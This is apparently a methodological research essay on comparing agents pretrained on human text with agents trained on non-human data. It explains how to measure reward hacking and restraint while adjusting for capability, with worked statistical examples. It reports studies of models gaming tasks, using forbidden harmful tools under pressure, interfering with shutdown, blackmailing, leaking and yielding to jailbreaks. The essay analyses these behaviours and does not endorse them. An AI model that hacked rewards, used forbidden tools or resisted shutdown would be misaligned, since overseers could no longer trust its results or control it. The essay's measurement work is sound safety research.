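A developer with a fixed budget needs that number, because the same money won't buy a non-human-data agent as skilled as the other agent. A consultant who adjusted for skill would report a benefit of only 5 points and leave out most of the hacks that the developer's customers would avoid.

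The same reasoning applies to faults in the data. If a developer is choosing between web pages and badly scanned old books, the scanning errors belong in the comparison because they would affect the finished agent, but they don't belong in a study of whether the way people wrote in 1930 makes agents more restrained.

The total effect holds only for the compute budget that produced it. If ten times the compute raised the agents' capabilities from 40 and 70 to 65 and 85, the same formula would give hacking rates of 14% and 1%. The total effect would shrink from −17 to −13 points, although the text-trained agent's extra restraint would still make a 5-point difference. A developer planning a large agent should therefore compare pairs trained on several budgets, as Levine and colleagues did for capability, to see whether the difference grows or shrinks as compute increases.

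It is also an average over many agents, and one pair can't show how much of a difference came from the data and how much from chance. The two copies of DORA, the Diplomacy agent, learned incompatible conventions although only their random starts differed. Repeating a comparison at talkie's scale would take 2 × 10²² operations for each additional model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varies the pretraining mix to study how bad behaviour learned on one task spreads to others, but it uses small models and artificial data, and describes the same experiment in natural language as too expensive to run at a meaningful scale. Comparisons should therefore start with pairs of small agents, which need less compute. If ten such pairs give conflicting results about which data leads to more hacking, a single large pair shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

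## Performance-matched comparisons

A performance-matched comparison is between agents that score equally on a measure of capability, even if one needed far more training to get there. If the scores are accurate, a difference in the skill they measure can't explain a difference in behaviour, so the comparison estimates the direct effect at the chosen level. In the two-agent example, matching at a true capability of 55 would give hacking rates of 18% and 13%, which differ by the correct 5 points.

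But those two agents scored 30 points apart with equal compute. Researchers can match their scores only by changing how they train or choose the agents, which makes the agents unequal in some other way.

### Ways to reach a match

The easiest method is to use an earlier version of the stronger agent. Developers usually save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training, so researchers can use the one at which the text-trained agent scored 40. But that checkpoint has learned from less human text than the finished agent. If restraint takes longer to learn than grammar and arithmetic, the comparison will understate any effect of human text on restraint.

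Enlarging the weaker agent's network avoids this but takes much more compute. In the last section, ten times the compute raised the non-human-data agent's capability from 40 to 65. If each factor of ten adds 25 points, the agent needs about 16 times the original compute to reach 70, enough to train a network four times as large on four times as many tokens. Size may also affect behaviour in ways that the capability score doesn't capture. For instance, a larger network can memorise more, including the answers to tests that appeared in its training data.

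Training the weaker agent for longer keeps the networks the same size, but gives that agent more data or more passes over the same data. If the extra training is reinforcement learning, it may also change the disposition that researchers want to measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models game their tasks more often, although some of them previously could not get far enough in complex tasks to hack. Suppose a star-trained agent needs 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a score that a text-trained agent reached in 1,000. If the star-trained agent then hacks more, the cause could be the extra 9,000 steps rather than its pretraining data.

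Researchers can also train many agents of each kind and compare those that happen to score the same. This requires no changes to the agents, but the matched agents will be unusual. At a score of 55, the non-human-data agents are strong for their kind and the text-trained ones are weak for theirs. Whatever made them strong or weak may also affect hacking, as the extra program code did in the earlier example.

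Each way of matching performance introduces a different confound, so it helps to match the same two kinds of agent in more than one way. Researchers could stop training one text-trained agent early, when it reaches 55, and train a smaller text-trained network to completion so that it also ends at 55. If both differ from an agent trained on non-human data by about the same amount, neither unfinished training nor network size is likely to explain the difference.

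### What to match on

A network's prediction loss is higher the less probability it assigned to what actually came next. Loss is precise and easy to measure, but it is a poor score for matching networks trained on different kinds of data, such as star measurements and prose. A network trained on stars of steady brightness could have almost no loss and be useless for anything else, while even an excellent language model will have some loss because it can't predict exactly what a writer will say.

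Giving both networks the same text to predict doesn't solve the problem. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They found that the two follow a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where each E is the lowest loss that a model trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ set the scale and bend of the curve. A model moves down its curve as it improves.

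The curve moved a lot when the researchers changed the pretraining data but barely moved when they changed the architecture, even from a standard transformer to Mamba, which processes sequences quite differently. To illustrate the effect of the data with invented values, suppose two models both have a loss of 0.9 on the same text, κ is 1 and both E's are 0.5. If K is 1 for the first model's data and 1.5 for the second's, their losses on the benchmark are 0.9 and 1.1.

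Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models with similar training losses will perform similarly on other tasks if they learned from the same data. Agents with different pretraining data don't meet that condition. The datasets in the study were all large collections of mostly English text, so replacing one with sensor readings would presumably change the relationship between training loss and performance on other tasks more than swapping one text dataset for another did.

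Good prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) compares agents built on the language model GPT-2 with agents that started from random weights, all trained on recorded play. The randomly initialized agents predicted the recorded actions better but earned lower rewards. One likely reason is that the recordings came from a player whose training had stopped early, so an agent that copied it closely would also copy its mistakes.

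General benchmarks are closer to what users care about, but most of their questions are in a human language. A star-trained agent may reason well and still lose marks because it reads that language poorly. Suppose this lowers its score by 10 points, so that an agent scoring 55 has a true capability of 65. By the formula, it hacks 14% of the time, compared with 13% for a text-trained agent whose score of 55 is accurate. Researchers might conclude from this one-percentage-point difference that human text adds almost no restraint.

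Success in the environment where researchers will count the hacks is the most relevant measure, because it reflects how often each agent gets stuck on those tasks. But the recorded score may already include hacking. Suppose two agents each pass 60 tasks out of 100. The text-trained agent solves 55 honestly and hacks 5, while the star-trained agent solves 40 honestly and hacks 20. Their scores match, but the star-trained agent solves 15 fewer tasks honestly, so part of the fourfold difference in hacking comes from its greater need to hack.

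Researchers therefore have to score true success separately, by inspecting solutions or running tests that the agent can't see. Even a count of honest solutions can underrate an agent that hacks, because when it takes a shortcut on a task, it doesn't show whether it could have solved that task honestly. A better measure of capability is success in a copy of the environment with all known exploits removed. Researchers can match agents on this measure, then count their hacks in the original environment. To study cooperation, they could match agents on games in which all players share one reward, then compare them in social dilemmas.

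### Equal scores and unequal skill

Every test score contains some luck, so when researchers match agents by score from two pools with different averages, the matched agents tend to differ in capability. Suppose the non-human-data agents have an average capability of 40 and the text-trained agents 70, and the researchers choose one of each with a score of 55. That score is high for the non-human-data agents, so some that reached it were lucky, and low for the text-trained agents, so some that got it were unlucky. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, make the same point about children: when two children from groups of different ability get equal scores, the one from the abler group has usually had worse luck.

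The size of the error depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. A formula by the statistician Truman Kelley, which Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias*, use for exam results, estimates the true score as

(1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × observed score.

With a reliability of 0.6, the calculation for the matched pair is as follows.

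| Agent | Observed score | Expected true capability | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human data | 55 | 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 55 = 49 | 20.4% |
| Human text | 55 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 55 = 61 | 10.6% |

The agents look equally skilled, but their skill differs by 12 points on average. Their hacking rates differ by 9.8 points, of which 5 come from disposition and 4.8 from the remaining difference in skill. The comparison therefore makes the effect of human text on restraint look nearly twice as large as it is.

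Wainer (2000) explains that, under Kelley's formula, the best estimate of each true score is the group mean if the test is completely unreliable and the observed score if it is perfectly reliable. In the example, the false part of the effect is 12 × (1 − reliability), which is 12 points for a completely unreliable test, 1.2 points at a reliability of 0.9, and zero for a perfectly reliable test. Matching on a noisy score therefore removes only part of the confound. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable*, called this a systematic bias of under-correction and advised researchers to match groups on true scores.

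The same error can hide a real difference. If hacking rose with capability, as in the version of the example with the formula 10 + 0.4 × capability + v, this pair would hack 29.6% and 29.4% of the time. The text-trained agent's greater capability would raise its hacking rate by almost as much as its restraint lowered it.

Errors of this kind have misled published research. Eriksson and Häggström simulated 105 children whose ability did not change between two tests, some of whom had more of a trait associated with higher ability. They then analysed the results as if comparing children with equal first scores. In more than 98% of 1,000 simulations, the trait falsely appeared to improve learning. They also re-examined a study which had concluded that children who place numbers more evenly along a line learn more from arithmetic lessons, and found that the bias could account for the whole effect.

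Matching is much safer when both groups come from the same population. Thorndike (1942) explains that their scores then regress towards the same mean, so luck affects both groups alike. This condition roughly holds for agents whose pretraining data differ only slightly, but not when one agent was trained on novels and the other on sensor readings.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing more, which is easier with agents than with children. An agent doesn't get tired, and if its weights stay fixed and its memory is cleared, it doesn't learn from earlier tests. By the standard formula for longer tests, quadrupling the number of questions would raise the reliability from 0.6 to about 0.86 and cut the false effect from 4.8 points to 1.7. Researchers should also retest each matched pair on new questions. If the two agents have equal capability, their scores will be about equal again. The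 pair in the table would instead score about 49 and 61.

Another remedy is to match agents on estimated true capability. For an expected true capability of 55, the researchers would pair a non-human-data agent that scored 65 with a text-trained agent that scored 45. The unequal scores look odd, and the method works only if the researchers have good estimates of the test's reliability and of each group's average score.

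Stopping an agent's training the first time it scores 55 creates a milder form of the problem, because the score that triggers the stop is likely to be lucky. An agent that improves slowly takes more tests near 55, so it has more chances to stop too soon. Retesting the chosen checkpoint would reveal this as well.

### What psychologists learned from matching children

Developmental psychologists have long used a similar design. To study a condition such as Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that delays language, they may compare affected children with one group of the same chronological age and another of the same mental age. Children in the second group get the same score on a standard test and are usually younger.

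According to *Using Developmental Trajectories to Understand Developmental Disorders* (Thomas, Annaz and colleagues, 2009), researchers call the development of children with a developmental disorder delayed if they do worse than other children of their own age but as well as those of the same mental age. They call it atypical if the children do worse than both groups.

Matching agents on compute is like matching people on chronological age, while matching them on performance is like matching on mental age. If a star-trained agent hacks more than a text-trained agent given the same compute, but no more than one with the same score, its extra hacking is probably due to lower skill. If it hacks more than both, a difference in disposition becomes more plausible.

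Psychologists also found that the result depends on the test they use for matching. Thomas and colleagues point out that language researchers could match children on the words they understand, the words they use or their grasp of grammar, and each choice assumes a theory about which ability matters. Averaging several tests doesn't avoid the choice. Children with a developmental disorder often have uneven abilities, while other children's abilities tend to rise together. Children matched on an average can therefore be ahead on one ability and behind on another, as Jarrold and Brock (2004) had warned in *To match or not to match*.

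The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose a text-trained agent scores 55 on both programming and forecasting, while a star-trained agent scores 30 on programming and 80 on forecasting. Both average 55. If programming skill is the only skill that affects hacking on a programming task, the formula gives hacking rates of 13% and 28%. Disposition still accounts for only 5 of the 15 points between them.

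A matching test also has to be neither too hard nor too easy. Two agents that both score zero may differ greatly in how close they are to solving the problems, and two agents with perfect scores can differ just as much in ability.

Russo and colleagues (2021) write that mistakes over whom to compare, and on what basis, still fatally flaw many studies of intellectual disability, even well-funded ones.

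Thomas and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves of performance plotted against age or mental age. They test people over a wide range of ages, then compare where each group's curve starts, how steeply it rises and whether it bends or levels off. In their illustrations, a group that developed more slowly and a group whose development followed an S-shaped curve had similar averages, so comparing averages would have missed the difference.

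For agents, this means plotting hacking against capability for many checkpoints of each kind. In the basic two-agent example, the plot shows two falling lines 5 points apart. If restraint matters only at a capability of 60 or more, the lines coincide below 60 and separate above it, so comparing a single pair of checkpoints matched at 55 would miss the difference.

Curves also let researchers change the capability measure after they choose the agents, whereas matched pairs require them to choose a test first. With curves, researchers can give every agent several tests and plot hacking against each score. If the two kinds of agent hack at different rates for a given forecasting score but at the same rate for a given programming score, programming skill probably explains the difference. If the rates still differ at equal scores on every plausible measure, skill becomes a less likely explanation.

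Curves require far more agents than a single match does, and tests that work over a wide range of ability. Noise affects curves in the same way as matched pairs. A curve made from different children may not show how any one child develops, so Thomas and colleagues advise following some of them over time. Similarly, a curve made from networks of different sizes may differ from the curve of one network as it trains, so researchers should plot the two separately.

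### Whether non-human data can produce an able agent

Researchers can match agents only at a skill level both can reach. Programs have mastered Go and chess without training on human games, but using a computer, writing software or negotiating requires much broader skills.

Some investors are betting that such an agent is possible. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes the plans of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. Silver, one of the main contributors to AlphaGo, thinks language models are limited by the human knowledge they are built on, and wants agents to learn mainly by trial and error. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion. The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it doesn't yet show that the idea works.

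Other researchers have trained language models on non-human data before training them on text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update simultaneously at each step according to their neighbours' states. Each grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had ten possible states. A small neural network with random weights supplied a different rule for each sequence, so a model could predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones.

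The researchers first trained the models on 164 million tokens of grids, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6%. Reasoning improved less. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Starting with the grids helped more than starting with an equal amount of extra text, or even 1.6 billion tokens of it.

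Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists and correctly nested brackets. In small models, training on brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long sequence from 10% to 98%. The gains disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences, so the structure of the data mattered. In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a little of this data at the start of training let them reach the same loss with only 55% of the usual English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

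Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, dispute how much these methods help. They repeated one of the cellular automata experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. But when they changed only the size of the random initial values in part of the network, the ordinary model improved by 9.0%, and the automata no longer gave an advantage. The earlier result therefore seems to have depended on poor initial values in the ordinary model.

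They also found that synthetic data never beat natural language when both shared a fixed compute budget. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better. Synthetic training added on top of the usual budget helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The models also lost their ability to predict the synthetic data once training on text began.

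Stern and colleagues suggest why extra text did worse than the grids in earlier work. Those studies trained on the extra text as a separate stage and reset the training procedure before the main text, which harmed the model in Stern and colleagues' own tests. However, their largest model had 881 million parameters, while Lee and colleagues went up to 3 billion and found that the gains on one dataset grew with model size. The question is therefore still open for large models, but anyone who reports a benefit now has to show it against a well-tuned ordinary model.

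Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) report similarly mixed results in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained small models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, proteins or piano music before training them on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these needed only about 60% as many tokens to reach the same loss on language. But their scores on language tests hardly changed, which is another reason not to match agents on loss. Extra English text lowered the loss much further. Piano music is a record of human behaviour, so it wouldn't count as non-human data here.

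For a comparison of dispositions, the dispute matters less than the fact that all of these models finish their pretraining on human text or code, usually on far more of it than of synthetic data. In the largest run by Lee and colleagues, the model trained on about 600 times as many tokens of web text as of cellular automata. They hope eventually to do all the pretraining on synthetic data, but they would still add a small, carefully chosen collection of text to teach the model what words mean. A model trained in any of these ways is a text-trained model with an unusual start, so we can't infer from its behaviour how an agent trained without human text would act.

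Nobody appears to have published a performance-matched comparison of how agents hack or cooperate when some are pretrained on human text and others on non-human data. The closest study is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which varies the text about AI in the training data, but all of its models were trained on human text. The models given extra examples of well-behaved AI scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on capability tests than the model trained on unfiltered data. In the two-agent example, a 4-point difference in capability would change the hacking rate by just 1.6 points.

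Researchers could run a small version of the missing test now in a simple video game, where agents can become skilled without text. They could add an exploit to the game, train one agent from scratch and build another on a language model, and compare how often each uses the exploit at several levels of skill. The agent trained from scratch may be unable to tell a clever move from a forbidden one, so the researchers would also have to penalise some exploits in training and check whether each agent later avoids similar ones.

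## Regressing behaviour on capability

Matching discards every agent that has no partner with the same capability score. Regression keeps every agent and uses them all to estimate how behaviour changes with capability.

### The steps and the equation

Researchers first give every agent the same capability benchmarks and combine the results into one score. They then count how often each agent hacks and fit the equation

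hacking rate = a + b × capability + g × human + error.

The variable "human" is 1 for an agent pretrained on human text and 0 for any other agent. The slope b is the change in hacking for each extra point of capability, and g is the difference in hacking between the two kinds of agent at equal capability. The error covers everything else that affects how much an agent hacks. Fitting the regression means choosing a, b and g to minimise the sum of the squared errors.

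In the two-agent example, a is 40, b is −0.4 and g is −5. Given many such agents and perfect capability scores, the regression would recover these numbers, and g would be the direct effect.

One can also estimate disposition from residuals, the gaps between each agent's actual hacking rate and the rate its capability predicts. However, fitting one line through all the agents without the data term, then comparing the average residuals of the two kinds, gives a different answer from a regression that includes the term. The text-trained agents are both more capable and more restrained, so the slope of that line includes some of the effect of restraint.

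Suppose there are equally many agents of each kind, with average capabilities of 40 and 70 and a standard deviation of 10 within each kind. A single line fitted to both kinds falls by 0.52 points per point of capability instead of 0.4, and the average residuals differ by 1.5 points instead of 5. Keeping the data term in the equation avoids this error.

### One score for capability

A common way to build the capability score comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure general ability. The title is the paper's term for passing off a gain in capability as progress on safety.

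They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most, and used each model's value on it as its capability score. This score captured 78.3% of the variation among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models.

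They next ranked the chat models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
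| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS behaved much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They noticed that scores rose with capability on tests of moral knowledge but not on tests of moral behaviour, though they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring it.

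They calculated correlations but did not study the residuals. Even a correlation of 82% leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained, and some of that could reflect disposition.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did examine the remainder. For up to 22 models, they combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a measure of knowledge. They removed the part of each safety ranking that this measure predicted, then correlated what was left of the rankings in pairs. Because they adjusted both rankings in each pair, they avoided the overly steep line.

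After this adjustment, models that completed less of the harmful work in the AgentHarm benchmark also tended to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, so knowledge doesn't explain why some models comply with harmful requests more than others. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model could score well because it uses tools badly, and a test of scientific knowledge wouldn't detect that.

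### When capability predicts little

If behaviour on a test barely depends on capability, there is little to adjust for. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a test, *PropensityBench*. They gave an agent a task and two tools, and told it that either tool would achieve the goal but that one was forbidden because it would cause harm. The permitted tool always returned an error. Messages then put the agent under growing pressure, such as from deadlines or financial losses. The score was the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool.

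In the earlier model of hacking as n × f × d, this design makes n and f nearly equal for all agents, because the permitted route fails for every agent and no agent has to discover the forbidden one. Differences in the score should therefore come mostly from d, the willingness to use the forbidden route.

The 12 models' scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was only about 0.10. The paper describes this comparison in both ways, so it is unclear whether better-rated models were slightly safer or slightly less safe. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from propensity.

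Twelve models are too few to establish this, though it may be true. A correlation of 0.10 among 12 models has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.6. Votes are also an imperfect measure of skill. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 62.1% between an earlier version of the same ratings and their capability score.

A score that correlates weakly with capability may still not capture a fixed disposition, because it can change with the test conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the warning about its consequences was the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose from 3.7% without pressure to 77.8% with it. The value of g could therefore differ greatly between these conditions.

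### Changes in behaviour instead of rates

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from AISI, varied 12 features of the situation and measured how each changed a model's behaviour, instead of comparing models' overall rates of misconduct. Some features, such as a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people it worked for, gave it a strategic reason to misbehave, while others, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, did not. The study covered 23 models, 11 simulated environments and 628,653 runs.

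One reason researchers study changes in how often a model does something is that a single rate has many possible explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may not care about surviving, or it may be reluctant to interfere with any process people have set up. Researchers can learn more by checking whether it interferes more often when interfering would work.

They measured changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a ban on hacking halved the odds for both agents in the two-agent example, one agent's rate would fall from 24% to about 14% and the other's from 7% to about 4%. The first drop is about three times as large in percentage points, but only because that agent started with a higher rate.

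To look for trends with capability, the researchers sorted the models into four groups, mainly by time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete. The overall influence of strategic features showed no trend with capability, but more capable models tended to react more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect of irrelevant text depended more on the model's developer than on its capability. Such text increased misconduct in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

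The regression behind these results has a separate intercept for every model in every environment. This intercept absorbs anything that makes a model misbehave more or less overall, including its capability. It would also absorb the overall effect of pretraining data, because each agent has only one pretraining history. If human text made agents more restrained by the same amount in every situation, the regression would not detect the effect.

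It could still show whether the two kinds of agent respond differently to a ban, an observer or a conflict of goals. Capability would remain a possible explanation for any difference, since an agent can't respond to a ban it doesn't understand. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is particularly hard to draw conclusions about differences in propensity between models, partly because the models differ so much in capability.

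### How noise in the capability score biases the result

A more basic problem with the regression described at the start of this section is that it adjusts for test scores instead of capability itself. In the two-agent example, let D be the difference in average capability between the two kinds of agent (30 points), and let r be the reliability of the capability score among agents of the same kind (0.6). The bias then arises in three steps.

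1. An agent that scores 10 points above the average for its kind has usually been a little lucky, and its true capability is only 10 × r, or 6, points above average. It therefore hacks 2.4 points less than average, not 4 points less. The regression finds a slope of r × b, or −0.24, instead of −0.4.
2. Luck cancels out over many agents, so the average scores of the two kinds still differ by 30 points. Their average hacking rates still differ by g + b × D, which is −5 − 12, or −17 points.
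3. The regression uses its slope to work out how much of those 17 points to attribute to capability. It gets r × b × D, or −7.2 points, when the right answer is −12.

Subtracting the third quantity from the second gives

estimated effect = g + b × D − r × b × D = g + (1 − r) × b × D.

The bias is therefore (1 − reliability) × slope × capability difference, or 0.4 × (−0.4) × 30 = −4.8 points. The regression estimate is −9.8 points, when the true difference is −5. If the two kinds of agent had the same disposition, the estimate would still be −4.8 points, almost as large as the real effect in the original example. Matching pairs by score produced the same error, because it also relies on equal scores meaning equal skill.

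Culpepper and Aguinis (2011), in *Using Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA) With Fallible Covariates*, point out that this bias arises only when the capability score is unreliable and the groups' average scores differ. But researchers adjust for capability because the groups differ greatly in it, so the bias tends to be largest when the adjustment is most needed.

If capability is measured with error, testing more agents doesn't remove the resulting bias and only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. In 120 simulated observations, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it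 felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they ran the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a false link between ice cream and drowning in 92% of cases.

They also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, usually between 0.3 and 0.7. At very low reliability, the noise hid all the relationships, including the false ones. False positives wouldn't drop off this way in a comparison of agents, because researchers know for certain which data each agent was trained on. Only the capability score is noisy, so the false effect keeps growing as the score's reliability falls.

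### Correcting for the noise

Researchers can correct this error if they know the score's reliability. One of the methods that Culpepper and Aguinis review, proposed by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1960, corrects the slope for the score's unreliability. In a large sample, this amounts to dividing −0.24 by 0.6, which gives −0.4. The adjusted difference is then −17 + 12, or −5 points, which is correct.

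The reliability has to be the reliability among agents of the same kind. Capability varies much more across both kinds combined, so the same test looks more reliable there. If the standard deviation of true capability within each kind is 10, the reliability is 0.6 within a kind but 0.83 in the combined collection. Using 0.83 would give an adjusted difference of −8.3 points, which still overstates the effect.

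Culpepper and Aguinis compared several corrections in thousands of simulated conditions. Errors-in-variables regression, which subtracts the estimated noise from the variation in the scores before fitting the line, performed best. Their simulated groups differed by at most one standard deviation, whereas the two kinds of agent here differ by three, so any mistake in the correction would matter more. An error of 0.05 in the fitted slope becomes 0.083 after dividing by 0.6, and multiplying by 30 shifts the estimated effect of the data by 2.5 points.

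When nobody knows the reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values. This sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed reliability. The table gives the results for the original example, where g is −5, and for the version in which the two kinds of agent have the same disposition. The true reliability is 0.6 in both.

| Assumed reliability | Estimated effect when the truth is −5 | Estimated effect when the truth is 0 |
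|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −9.8 | −4.8 |
| 0.8 | −8.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.6 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | −2.6 | +2.4 |
| 0.4 | +1.0 | +6.0 |

In the middle column, human text appears to reduce hacking at any assumed reliability above about 0.42, which is a fairly safe conclusion if the capability test is decent. In the right-hand column, the apparent benefit disappears at an assumed reliability of 0.6, so claiming it would require good evidence that the test's reliability is higher than 0.6.

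Some corrections for measurement error work poorly when tests are unreliable. Simulation-extrapolation, for example, adds extra noise to the scores, measures how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to scores with no noise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021) found that it gave biased results when reliability was below 0.8.

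Latent-variable models treat capability as a hidden quantity and each benchmark as a noisy measure of it. They estimate the noise from how well the benchmarks agree, so researchers don't have to assume how large it is. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on data from 604 people who had reported how often they did various things and completed two personality questionnaires, both of which measured extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, a person's two scores for the same trait often seemed to predict behaviour independently, as if they measured different traits, but this almost never happened in the latent-variable model.

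Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend the idea by treating propensity as a hidden quantity. The battery from Romero and colleagues is meant to supply the test items, each with a lower and upper limit. Researchers use instructions to push the agent towards either end of a scale from −3 to 3, record its answers, and work out its position on the scale. Because the limits are set in advance, researchers can place one agent without first testing a large group. But an agent pretrained on sensor data might misread the items or the instructions, and the model could then wrongly estimate an unusual propensity.

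### Comparing agents that do not overlap

Even perfect capability scores don't show how a group behaves at capability levels where it has no agents. If the non-human-data agents all have capabilities between 30 and 50 and the text-trained agents all have capabilities between 60 and 80, no two agents of different kinds are equally capable. The regression still produces a value for g, but only by extending each group's line into a range where that group has no agents.

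The answer then depends on how hacking changes with capability in the gap between the two groups. Suppose the two kinds of agent have identical dispositions, and each extra point of capability lowers hacking by 0.2 points up to 50, by 1 point between 50 and 60, and by 0.2 points above 60. At the two averages, 40 and 70, the hacking rates differ by 14 points. The slope within each group is −0.2, so the regression attributes 6 of the 14 points to capability and the other 8 to human text. It fits every agent perfectly, so the researchers could not tell from the data that the 8 points are wrongly attributed.

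A steep stretch like this is quite plausible, because Pan and colleagues saw sudden drops as networks grew. Hacking might fall just as suddenly once agents can do a task honestly.

A straight line can also mislead when the groups do overlap. In the earlier table of weak, middling and strong agents, hacking rose from 4.5% to 15% and fell back to 4.5%. A line fitted to those three points is flat. Researchers who used its slope would make no adjustment for capability, and would attribute the whole 10.5-point difference between a group of weak agents and a group of middling ones to the pretraining data. A falling relationship also has to flatten somewhere, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests even the strongest models still had a gap above zero.

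Researchers can fit a curve, or add a term that lets g change with capability. The second option suits cases like the earlier one, where restraint mattered only above a capability of 60. Both options require agents of each kind with similar capability. Without such agents, it is better to report no estimate.

### Too few agents, and nearly all of one kind

Most studies of this type use existing models, because training dozens of new ones is expensive. Wang and colleagues show how much the results can depend on which models are included. Their first seven models showed an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

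The link between capability and misconduct was also unstable. Across 21 models, more knowledgeable models did worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. Across 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16. Using the first figure would adjust for capability much more strongly than using the second, but the samples are small and the gap between the correlations may be due to chance.

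Models from one developer tend to share training data and safety methods, so 20 models from five developers provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can create similar links between models from different companies. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Within a single developer's models, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero.

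The developer can therefore be a confounder, as laboratory wealth was in the earlier example. Factors that affect both skill and hacking, such as the extra program code in that example, also bias the regression.

For the question about human text, though, the decisive problem is that nearly all public models learned from it. The variable "human" is 1 in every row of the table, so we can't estimate g from such models, however much data we collect. Chess programs and protein models did not learn from human text, but they can't be tested on the benchmarks.

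Testing a collection of public language models before the comparison can show how reliable a benchmark is and how hacking changes with capability among text-trained agents. Using the same slope for agents trained on star measurements would assume that capability affects hacking in the same way for both kinds of agent, which is one of the things the comparison is meant to test.

Adding a few agents with non-human pretraining would create another difficulty, because the first principal component is whatever the agents differ on most. If most of the benchmarks are in English, that could be the ability to read English, which separates the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. The "capability" score would then mostly indicate which kind of pretraining data an agent had, and the regression couldn't separate the effect of capability from the effect of pretraining data.

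### Building the agents for the purpose

A better approach is to train one agent for each combination of pretraining data, compute budget and random start. Two kinds of data, five budgets and four random starts would give 40 agents. One team would give them all the same post-training, which would remove differences between developers. Comparing agents that differ only in their random start would show how much hacking varies by chance.

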